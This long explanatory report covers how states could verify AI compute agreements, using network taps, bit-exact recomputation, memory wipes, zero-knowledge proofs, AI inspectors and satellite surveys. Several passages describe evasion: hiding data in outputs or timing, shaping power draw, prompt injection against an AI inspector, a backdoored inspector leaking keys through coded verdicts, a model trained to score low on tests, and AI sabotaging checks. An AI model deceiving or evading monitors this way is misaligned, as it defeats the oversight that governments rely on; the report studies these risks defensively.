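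Building limits into chips could hurt chip companies' sales, because customers may avoid a product that a foreign government can disable. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in costs, or 5% if regulations required it. Those figures leave out lost sales, which could matter much more to Nvidia.

### AI chips and home computers

A rule that applies only to AI chips has to define them. PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high-end GPUs* reported that the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton announced in May 2025, used export categories that include the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The best gaming cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100 in raw performance.

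Readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten debated whether regulators could single out AI chips in the comments on *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. One asked how a chip could handle graphics but not AI, since both rely on linear algebra. Another predicted that companies would design chips just below any legal threshold, that these would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would widen the rules until they covered nearly every computer. Others replied that AI chips are specialised enough for officials to recognise, and that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time.

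Defining AI chips by their memory and chip-to-chip links would probably work better than defining them by speed alone. Nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory goes into AI chips, while gaming cards mostly use cheaper kinds. Chipmakers could still try to design around the definition, but a chip with slow memory and slow links is much less useful for training large models.

Alexander's post argues that ordinary devices can stay outside the rules for now. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many for anyone to use in secret. The largest decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used AI chips. The plan calls for new measures only if production of consumer hardware seems likely to double, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments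 could then cap production and let companies trade permits, or require consumer chips to be unsuitable for training AI.

The idea of redesigned consumer chips alarmed one reader, who did not want anyone else deciding what a home computer could do and already avoided Nvidia's gaming cards because they limited cryptocurrency mining. Petrie and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard, a "bill of rights" that would let chips run in small groups or run approved programs even without a valid licence. These rights would be irrevocable, so no one could reliably fix a loophole in them.

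The same reader would accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary 120-volt outlet. Most current proposals nearly meet that condition. An American household outlet supplies roughly 1.8 kilowatts, while a system of eight H100s draws about 10, and MIRI's treaty would not require anyone to declare fewer than 16 H100s. But the reader also wanted the threshold to rise as home computers improved. Better algorithms lower the safe threshold, because they let people train more dangerous models on the same hardware. If a home computer could train a dangerous model, governments would have to choose between limiting home computers and accepting the danger.

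## Checking what a declared data centre computes

A government can register every AI chip in a data centre and still not know what the chips are doing. The same chips can run a chatbot for customers and later train a forbidden model. The verifier (the party that checks) therefore needs evidence of what the chips are computing, but the prover (the party that owns them) will not want to hand over its model weights, training methods or customers' messages. If the two are rival states, the verifier also can't rule out that the prover has rigged its chips to give false reports, and the prover will worry that the verifier could use its instruments to steal secrets.

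*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that a few years of intense work would probably make it possible. The report reached this conclusion under the pessimistic assumptions that developers could train large models across many small sites, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses of AI.

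### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must check that declared jobs are what the owner says they are, that those jobs obey the rules, that they account for all the computing at known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres elsewhere. States could draw on six largely independent layers of evidence:

| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main drawback |
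|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | The closest view of the computation | Both sides must trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that passes through cables | Engineers can add them to existing machines | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work | Engineers can add them to existing machines | The analysis has unsolved technical problems |
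| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Governments could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | Needs no consent | Other countries can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so a cheater would have to get past several at once. But they expect that determined states could circumvent the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

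*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the work an operator could hide from a verifier who reads the data centre's power meter and knows which number format the declared work uses. Extra assumptions, for example about the kind of work a cheat would do, lower that limit about twentyfold, but a cheat may violate them. In an informal test, a researcher asked an AI model to write a training program whose power use, plotted over time, would trace the outline of a reclining man, and the result was fairly close. An operator with that much control over power use could probably make training look like other work.

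New functions inside AI chips would take years to spread, but Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. That difference explains much of the current interest in network taps.

### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how taps could fit into a complete system. Naci Cankaya works at MIRI and published the design in 2026 as a working draft, so that engineers and security experts would have something specific to criticise. It would work like this:

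1. Network taps copy all the data that enters or leaves a monitored group of machines. For inference, the group could be a few hundred chips. For training, it might have to be the whole cluster.
2. The tap converts each batch of data into a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.
3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. They act as commitments, because the prover can't substitute different data later without changing the hashes.
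4. The prover stores the original data, along with a list of which job each stretch of traffic belongs to.
5. At any later date, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must put the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre.
6. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes and run the job again from its declared inputs.
7. If the results match, the computers check whether the job was legal, for instance whether it used an approved model. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

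Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A splitter, little more than two strands of glass fibre fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends out. The prover recomputes the hashes to confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. Inside the room, at least three sets of computers from different suppliers receive the same data. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last, and nothing leaves until their results match.

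The room can use fast commercial AI chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives these chips the inputs of a job but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so they can produce the answer only by doing the calculation. Cankaya considers this more realistic than designing a complex chip that rival states would both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

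Harack and colleagues propose checking in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya's version keeps confidential data on the prover's premises, which companies and militaries would probably prefer. But it needs a secure room at every site, and each room is another place where secrets could leak.

A prover that cannot supply the data behind a hash fails the check. A result that doesn't match is harder to interpret, because it could come from a false declaration, a faulty part or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cheating becomes safe if governments excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya wants governments to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but does not specify a procedure.

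### How many jobs to check

The verifier can afford to recompute only a tiny share of the work. If the verifier checks a random share *s* of all jobs and the prover cheats on *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

detection = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose the verifier checks one job in 1,000 and the prover spreads its cheating over 3,000 jobs:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,000 = 0.95

As with spot checks on registered chips, the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. A verifier who checks 3,000 jobs at random has a 95% chance of catching a prover that cheats on one job in 1,000, however many jobs there are in total.

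Checking even a small percentage of requests can be a lot of work. In one of Cankaya's examples, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so checking 0.1% of them would mean checking 17 million. If the prover cheated on only a million requests a day, 3,000 daily checks would have a 16% chance of exposing it on the first day and a 95% chance within 17 days. Sampling is therefore suited to detecting large training runs, which take weeks or months, but would do little to catch a single forbidden request, such as one for help with a weapon.

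These calculations assume that the prover can't predict which jobs the verifier will choose, and that recomputing a false job always exposes it. They also assume that the prover wants to look honest. A government that no longer cared about being discovered could unplug the taps, though the verifier would notice.

### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation works best if an honest job gives exactly the same result the second time, but on AI chips it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). If the verifier accepts near matches to allow for this, a cheat can hide information in the differences.

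Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of these differences are not random. Two widely used inference programs, without modification, gave identical results down to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the model weights and their number format
- the software versions
- the way the operator had divided the model among chips
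- the batch size

Normally only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the prover would have to record one extra number per step. The exceptions were certain models in compressed integer formats, for which the software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Each layer of the model has a feed-forward part and a more complicated attention part. The program reproduced the feed-forward part exactly for four types of Nvidia chip and matched all 71 million values in a test of the attention part.

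This method is slow but practical for small samples. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 typical requests a day to a large model would occupy about three server processors. Imitating the rounding would raise that to at least 30. The verifier would need thousands of processors to check ten times as many requests, each about 17 times as long.

Developers can also make their software add numbers in a fixed order. An early version of this approach reduced the number of requests a chip could handle by about 20%, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, so every machine produces the same bits. Developers would have to convert their models to use this method.

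Checking training is less certain to work, because Cankaya tested only inference and training software has more steps that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Alternatives with a predictable order exist, and some leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable.

### Guarding the exits

Hashes are useful only if the prover can't send results out by another route. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway between a data centre and the outside world.

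The gateway hashes the content of all traffic and removes places to hide messages. The label on each packet of internet data contains some numbers that the sender can choose freely. The gateway replaces these with random numbers that both sides generate together, each committing to its contribution before seeing the other's. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries almost no information.

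The largest remaining leak would be in the AI's answers. If the verifier accepts near matches, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). For a very large data centre running at full capacity, this would come to

200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in a little over two days. A prover that faked hardware failures to send messages could leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Exact recomputation would stop most of the larger leak, so it would help the verifier more than any further improvement to the gateway.

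The gateway exists only as a design and a simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built devices that clean traffic at the higher speed, though not for two parties that distrust each other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

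Machines can also leak information through radio signals, sound and power lines. Cankaya thinks defenders should aim to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, since stopping them completely is much harder. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But a customer's message or the idea behind a new training method could leak in seconds. The isolated room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because the verifier's computers handle the prover's secrets there.

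Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of a data centre. Taps on the much faster connections inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, and would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. These inner taps would make it harder to run secret work whose results leave the building later. Similar equipment already monitors trading at the German stock exchange. Short copper cables are harder to tap than optical fibre, and Cankaya expects manufacturers would need at least a year to start making taps for them.

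### Slowing the connections between racks

Plan A combines taps and recomputation with other checks. In July 2026 a researcher who claimed no special expertise reviewed the open questions about these checks. A contributor to the plan and other specialists answered and corrected parts of the review.

One check is to cap the speed of the links between racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. Racks usually have a very fast network for exchanging training results and another for requests and answers. Plan A would remove the fast one. The reviewer pointed out that the remaining network may be only about four times slower, so the verifier would also have to cap that network's speed. A rack that generates text might need only a few megabytes per second, which suggests a cap of 10 megabytes per second.

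For a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), one training update in 8-bit numbers is 10^12 bytes, and sending it would take

10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Conventional training shares an update after every step. If a step takes about ten seconds, as the reviewer assumed, the cap would slow this training by a factor of about 10,000. But developers have learned to train with smaller and less frequent updates. The reviewer scaled up one such method, used to train Covenant-72B, and estimated that the cap would slow it only about tenfold. The slowdown may be greater, since Covenant-72B's training used 20 copies of the model in parallel and a leading developer would need thousands. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

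The reviewer wanted to slow training a thousandfold, assuming that 0.1% of the world's computing power might remain hidden. With any greater slowdown, a cheat would do better to use the hidden chips. If 1.5% is hidden, as Plan A assumes elsewhere, the same reasoning gives a target of only about 67-fold. A tenfold slowdown would fall short of both targets.

Such a low cap would also interfere with legal work, because video generation sends out a lot of data and AI agents that watch a screen take in a lot. The contributor to Plan A warned against a generous cap on incoming data, because a declared inference centre could then give more help to a training project elsewhere.

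### Wiping the memory

Plan A would also have operators wipe the racks' memory from time to time and reload only approved models. The contributor described the wipes as a backup in case some data escapes the verifier's checks on everything that comes out. Wipes also reinforce the speed cap. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack can send out only 864 gigabytes in a day, so a daily wipe would erase a full trillion-parameter update before the rack had finished sending it.

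The verifier needs proof that the wipe happened. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, tested a method in which the verifier sends a short starting number and the machine uses it to calculate new data that fills its whole memory. The verifier then asks for the data at random locations and allows one millisecond for each reply. If the machine had kept something else at one of those locations, it would have to recalculate the missing data before replying. The firm's test processor could do 40,900 of the necessary calculations in a millisecond, so the firm designed the method to require at least 65,536 for each missing value.

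This security makes the wipe slow, because the machine also has to calculate many intermediate values. Filling 130 gigabytes in one piece would have taken about 61 hours. The engineers divided the memory into smaller blocks, which needed far fewer intermediate values. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports these results:

- On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the method wiped more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached drive.
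- Measurements on a server with Nvidia H200 chips imply that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes without its storage drives.
- With 15 terabytes of drives, the wipe could take more than 24 hours. The test drive promised 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged about 160.

The times for the GB200 are extrapolations, and Amodo Design corrected its first results because they left out part of the security requirement. Drives also contain spare capacity that ordinary commands can't reach, which the reviewer estimated at roughly 110 terabytes for a full rack. The contributor to Plan A proposed keeping the drives outside the racks, which would remove both the delay and most of the unwiped storage. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would then take up about 3% of a rack's working time, plus the time to reload the model.

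### Proofs that reveal nothing

Zero-knowledge proofs could make the isolated room unnecessary, because they let the prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. But they are slow to generate: the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had correctly processed 2,048 tokens.

Proving only a random sample of requests reduces the computation needed. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that the prover had cheated on less than 0.028% of requests. For a model 100 times as large, the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet, if the computation per proof keeps growing with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

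The July reviewer reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In experiments with tiny models, producing a proof took over a million times as long as the original calculation. If a data centre reserved 0.1% of its computing power for proofs, it could still prove about one token in a billion. The contributor to Plan A had assumed that every token would need a proof, and agreed that proving only a sample made the idea more practical.

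The reviewer then found a mistake in the original estimate of how much data a cheat could send unnoticed. Each step produces a token and about 30 kilobytes of intermediate data that later steps use. A billion false steps could therefore carry tens of terabytes, rather than the few gigabytes the review had estimated. That is enough for many copies of a trillion-parameter model. The discussion also didn't settle how much computation the proofs would take. Experts the contributor consulted thought each proof would have to cover all the earlier tokens in a conversation, which could require about 10,000 times as much computation, but the reviewer didn't see why.

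Rounding causes trouble here too, because these proofs work most naturally with whole numbers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen parts of a calculation for models of up to 70 billion parameters. The proof covers a standardised rerun, so it is not evidence that the original calculation ran on the prover's chips. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation, in which the prover commits to a record of the whole calculation and then opens a few entries. Its security depends partly on statistical patterns in how neural networks calculate.

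### Telling training from inference

A successful rerun shows that the prover ran the program it declared, but the reviewer noted that it doesn't show whether the program was training a model. The contributor to Plan A explained that governments would keep a list of approved inference programs and model weights, and inspectors would only have to confirm that each job used items on the list. This would work well for models that rarely change, but developers who improve their software every week would need frequent approvals.

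Another researcher in the discussion described a rule called compartmentalisation, which might let the prover keep its programs secret. Each job could use only a fixed set of weights and code, a small amount of new input and a limited amount of computing. If the limit on new input were two megabytes, or about a million tokens of text, training on a trillion tokens would exceed it about a million times over. Splitting the training into small jobs would not easily get around the rule, because each job would need as input the current state of the half-trained model, perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes. The reviewer found the idea promising but had not yet worked out whether it was sound.

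Training and inference are already becoming harder to tell apart, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Cankaya's design partly allows for this, because it records individual jobs and lets inspectors examine old records under new rules. Inspectors can do this only if the prover has kept the data, so an agreement would have to specify how long the data must be kept.

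### The first pilots

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical test that checks whether an output came from the declared model while allowing for small rounding differences. Amodo has described the set-up but has not yet reported results.

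Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a different kind of trial on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This trial may be more informative for a treaty between rivals, because a system that works with a cooperative operator could still fail against a hostile one.

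Cankaya hopes governments could use parts already on sale to install a complete system within weeks or months of deciding to. Nobody has built one yet, and the gateway, the isolated room and the memory checks still need testing against skilled attackers.

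## Using AI systems for inspection work

Inspectors can check a job against a list of approved programs without using judgement, but they need judgement to decide whether new code amounts to forbidden research or whether a model's answers helped someone build a weapon. Human inspectors who read the evidence would learn the secrets of the party being inspected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. An AI system could read far more than any team of inspectors, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards.

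In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI estimate how feasible several uses of AI are and how long they would take to develop:

| Use of AI | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading secret material and releasing only a harmless result | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Screening a model's requests and answers for forbidden content | Medium | 1 to 2 years |
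| Logging what AI systems do in chip factories and AI research | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Recognising jobs from power use and similar readings, after inspectors have briefly seen the code | High | Under 2 years |
| Training AI models to refuse to help break an agreement | Medium | 1 to perhaps 100 years |

These estimates are more than a year old. Models have improved a lot since then, so the parts that depend on a model's skill may be closer than the table suggests, though those that depend on trusted hardware or on resisting deliberate deception probably aren't.

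### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose an agreement bans the training of new general-purpose models, and the verifier has picked one job at random from a declared data centre. An AI inspector has to answer a single question, which is whether the job's code trains such a model. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe how parties that distrust each other could use an AI model as a neutral go-between. In an isolated room like the one Cankaya has designed, the inspection could work like this:

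1. The two governments agree on a model, the exact wording of the question, the files the model may read and the answers it may give. They test the model on sample jobs, some of which contain violations.
2. They hash the model's weights, the question and the surrounding software. Each side checks these hashes whenever the model loads, so neither can substitute another version.
3. The prover supplies the job's files, and computers in the room check them against the hashes that the network tap sent out earlier. The model sees only these files. It has no internet connection and no record of earlier inspections.
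4. The model picks an answer from a short list, such as "yes", "no" or "unsure". Separate software blocks anything else.
5. All three sets of computers in the room run the model, and the answer leaves only if they agree.
6. The operators erase the working memory and turn off the power, so that nothing carries over to the next case. The prover keeps the original files in case the verifier wants to check them again.

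A "yes" would only start an investigation. For a similar filter on requests to AI models, Scher and Thiergart suggest sending flagged material to a multinational committee with no outside communications.

Allowing an inspector only four possible answers limits how much it could leak. Each verdict carries at most two bits, so 3,000 verdicts a day carry at most 6,000 bits. A rigged inspector that used its answers as a code would need more than three million years to send a one-terabyte model. However, it could send a 256-bit encryption key in 128 answers, or about an hour. Running the inspector on three sets of computers would not prevent this, because a model with a backdoor would give the same coded answers on all of them. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open problem.

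Scher and Thiergart's answer is an "Evaluations Bot" that the countries would design together. It would test each country's models for dangerous abilities, if necessary by trying many approaches and retraining the model. Because it would have to run experiments as well as read files, it would need closer supervision than a bot that only reads files. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) sets out three requirements for an AI agent that handles secrets on someone else's computers: isolated computation, components that others can verify, and supervised actions that people can trace to whoever is responsible.

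FlexHEGs, the guarded chips described earlier, could run simpler tests automatically during training. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could halt training if a model scored above an agreed limit. They are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but warn that a developer might train a model to score low on the test, which they call a very difficult open problem.

### Reading code and files

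Sealed verdicts have a precedent in nuclear arms control. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. An AI inspector would need much more complicated hardware and software.

A language model can already do an inspector's job in a basic form. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, which Cankaya summarises, a model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The protocol depends on security features in commercial chips, which rival states may not trust. Shumailov and colleagues found that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not guarantee that a model retained no information between cases, so operators would have to switch the chips off and on again.

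Shumailov and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, a problem with an exact answer. They showed it a thousand random networks of coloured points and asked whether each was coloured so that no two connected points matched. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the valid colourings. This is weak evidence about today's models. But the model succeeded more often when asked to write a program to do the check, which is still a sensible way to use AI. If a question has an exact answer, both sides can read and test the program instead of trusting the model's judgement.

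The prover writes everything the inspector reads, so it could hide text in the files that tricks the model into a false verdict (prompt injection). Using a model with published weights makes this easier, because the prover can practise on its own copy. But if the weights are secret, the prover can't check the model for backdoors. A partial remedy is to recheck the stored records years later with better software, so that a cheating prover would have to fool models that don't exist yet.

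### Recognising jobs and reconciling records

Some AI inspectors would work without seeing the code. Hausenloy and Li, whose work Cankaya describes, used Anthropic's Claude to build one that read a chip's power use, memory use, clock speed and temperature. In a demonstration it judged whether the chip was training or running a model, estimated the model's size and listed its evidence. Scher and Thiergart point out that earlier successes at this kind of classification did not involve an operator trying to deceive the classifier.

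One proposal would make deception harder by giving inspectors brief access to the code. The inspectors would confirm that a data centre was running, say, a popular chatbot, record the chips' readings, and train a classifier on them. If later readings strayed from that pattern, the inspectors could ask to see the code again. To deceive them, the prover would have to imitate that particular job instead of inference in general. But every major software change would require another visit, and the inspectors might have to live on site for months with little outside contact. In an informal test, an AI-written program has already controlled a chip's power use closely, so describing the proposal's feasibility as "high" seems optimistic.

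AI could also compare shipping and customs records with the chip register, though this is still only an idea. A language model could read forms in several languages, match two spellings of a company's name, and flag a shipment that weighs too little for the servers it supposedly contains. It could not fill in weights that nobody recorded, and it would probably fail to detect forged papers that agreed with one another. It may be most useful for choosing which warehouses inspectors visit first. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more physical way to monitor the supply chain, in which drones from several countries follow chips and chipmaking machines to their destinations.

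### A thousand false alarms for every real one

Violations will be rare in most of these records, and that makes even an accurate classifier hard to use. Suppose inspectors screen 10 million records, of which one in 100,000 is a violation, with a classifier that is right 99% of the time:

real violations flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

legal records flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

An AI inspector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Checking only a sample of requests doesn't improve the ratio. An inspector that read 3,000 requests a day would raise about 30 false alarms daily and come across a real violation about once a month.

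A second classifier could recheck whatever the first one flagged. If it was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 1,000 false alarms would remain alongside 98 real violations. But language models tend to learn from similar data, so the two would probably make many of the same mistakes.

It may be better for a filter to miss more violations if it also raises fewer false alarms. Scher and Thiergart argue that a filter for AI requests can miss many violations and still be useful, because serious cheating would take many requests and proof of even one would matter. Suppose a filter catches only 5% of violations but wrongly flags just one legal record in 10 million. If it checked 10 million legal records and 100 violations, inspectors could expect about five real alarms and one false one, and the chance of missing every violation would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%. This works only if the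 filter's misses are independent of each other, and a cheat who found one reliable disguise could use it every time.

Anthropic already uses an AI system, Clio, to look for misuse in private data. Clio analyses how customers use Claude and passes only broad summaries to staff. According to Cankaya, it catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic has deliberately not connected it to automatic enforcement. Governments would have even more reason to let people decide whom to accuse.

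False alarms are harmful partly because investigating them exposes secrets. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses this history as a warning for AI agreements, arguing that better AI analysis makes violations easier to detect but also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. A sealed AI inspector reduces this problem for code and files, but not for power readings or other data that the verifier takes home.

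### Building the checking tools faster

Well before the first inspection, AI could write the software for network taps and isolated rooms, then search it for flaws. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. It recommends that the US government speed up work on verification tools.

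Models can also help write machine-checked proofs that a program does what its designers specified. This suits the small devices that control what leaves a data centre. Cankaya cites an experimental one, built to check a processor's output before releasing it, whose design took only 3,543 lines of code. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, warns that such proofs depend heavily on the statement of the theorem, which human experts often have to check. For example, a proof that a gateway releases only approved verdicts might not cover information hidden in their timing.

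AI can clearly do this kind of software work, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce a verification system that withstands a hostile state. Factories would still need time to make the devices, and engineers would have to install and test them.

### What AI takes away

The same skills also help people break the tools. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency had called the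 discoveries a "significant threat" a few days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

Location checks, operating licences and firmware updates all rely on digital signatures, so anyone who could forge the signatures could defeat these controls. The companies have not named the signature algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the controls are at risk.

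Designers should still plan for signature methods to fail, especially if, like Petrie, they build the checks into a chip's circuits. Newer methods may have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no system in use was affected. Requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics would protect a device if only one method failed. Inspectors could also count chips by hand, which requires no cryptography.

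By mid-November 2026, more than twice as many software flaws had been recorded as in all of 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. That makes logs of AI research less useful to inspectors, since a log may show what a model did but not why.

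A government that wanted to cheat could also ask its AI systems for help. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse, but the government would control the training and could remove the refusal. The most demanding scenario for security planners has been an operation with about 1,000 people, years to work and up to $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart write that if AI reaches the level of human experts, a top-priority state operation might use something more like 100,000 such systems. Defenders could use AI too, but they cannot replace chips and sensors as quickly as an attacker can try new ideas.

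Using a stronger AI inspector raises the problem behind the "weak act" argument again, because a model able to detect every disguise might be too capable to trust. Scher and Thiergart warn that an AI system with aims of its own could sabotage the checks it was supposed to protect. They expect today's verification methods to fail against superintelligent AI, and think that trying to design methods now that would work is probably futile.

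## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A government could pass every inspection of its declared data centres and still run a covert project, meaning AI development on chips hidden from those who enforce a restriction. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into controlling the use of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller sites will be enough to break the rules as algorithms improve, and small sites are hard to find. However, if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they only have to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began.

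### Counting what the factories made

Inspectors could compare factory output with the chip register to see how many chips they still have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten made a rough version of this count using Epoch AI's public data. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

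That gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is worryingly high. A million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Governments could count chips more accurately than Epoch because they can demand sales records. But as the stock grows, the same percentage error leaves more chips unaccounted for, and 1% of 200 million chips is two million. Inspectors may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten did their count, Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips.

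### What satellites can see

Most large AI data centres have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts use these features to estimate a site's computing power:

1. They find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images.
2. They count the cooling units, and the fans on each, in high-resolution images.
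3. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
4. They add up the units and convert the total into the power available for computers.
5. They divide that by the power each chip needs. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner has recently bought.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Where Epoch had another value to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, although Epoch had used some of these values to tune the model. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook condensers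 in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

Epoch AI's project covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This is impressive for a research group working mostly from public sources, but most of the sites are in the United States and many of their owners advertise them. Only three of the 86 are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch also misses many data centres under 100 megawatts. Large buildings can be hard to assess too. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious outdoor cooling.

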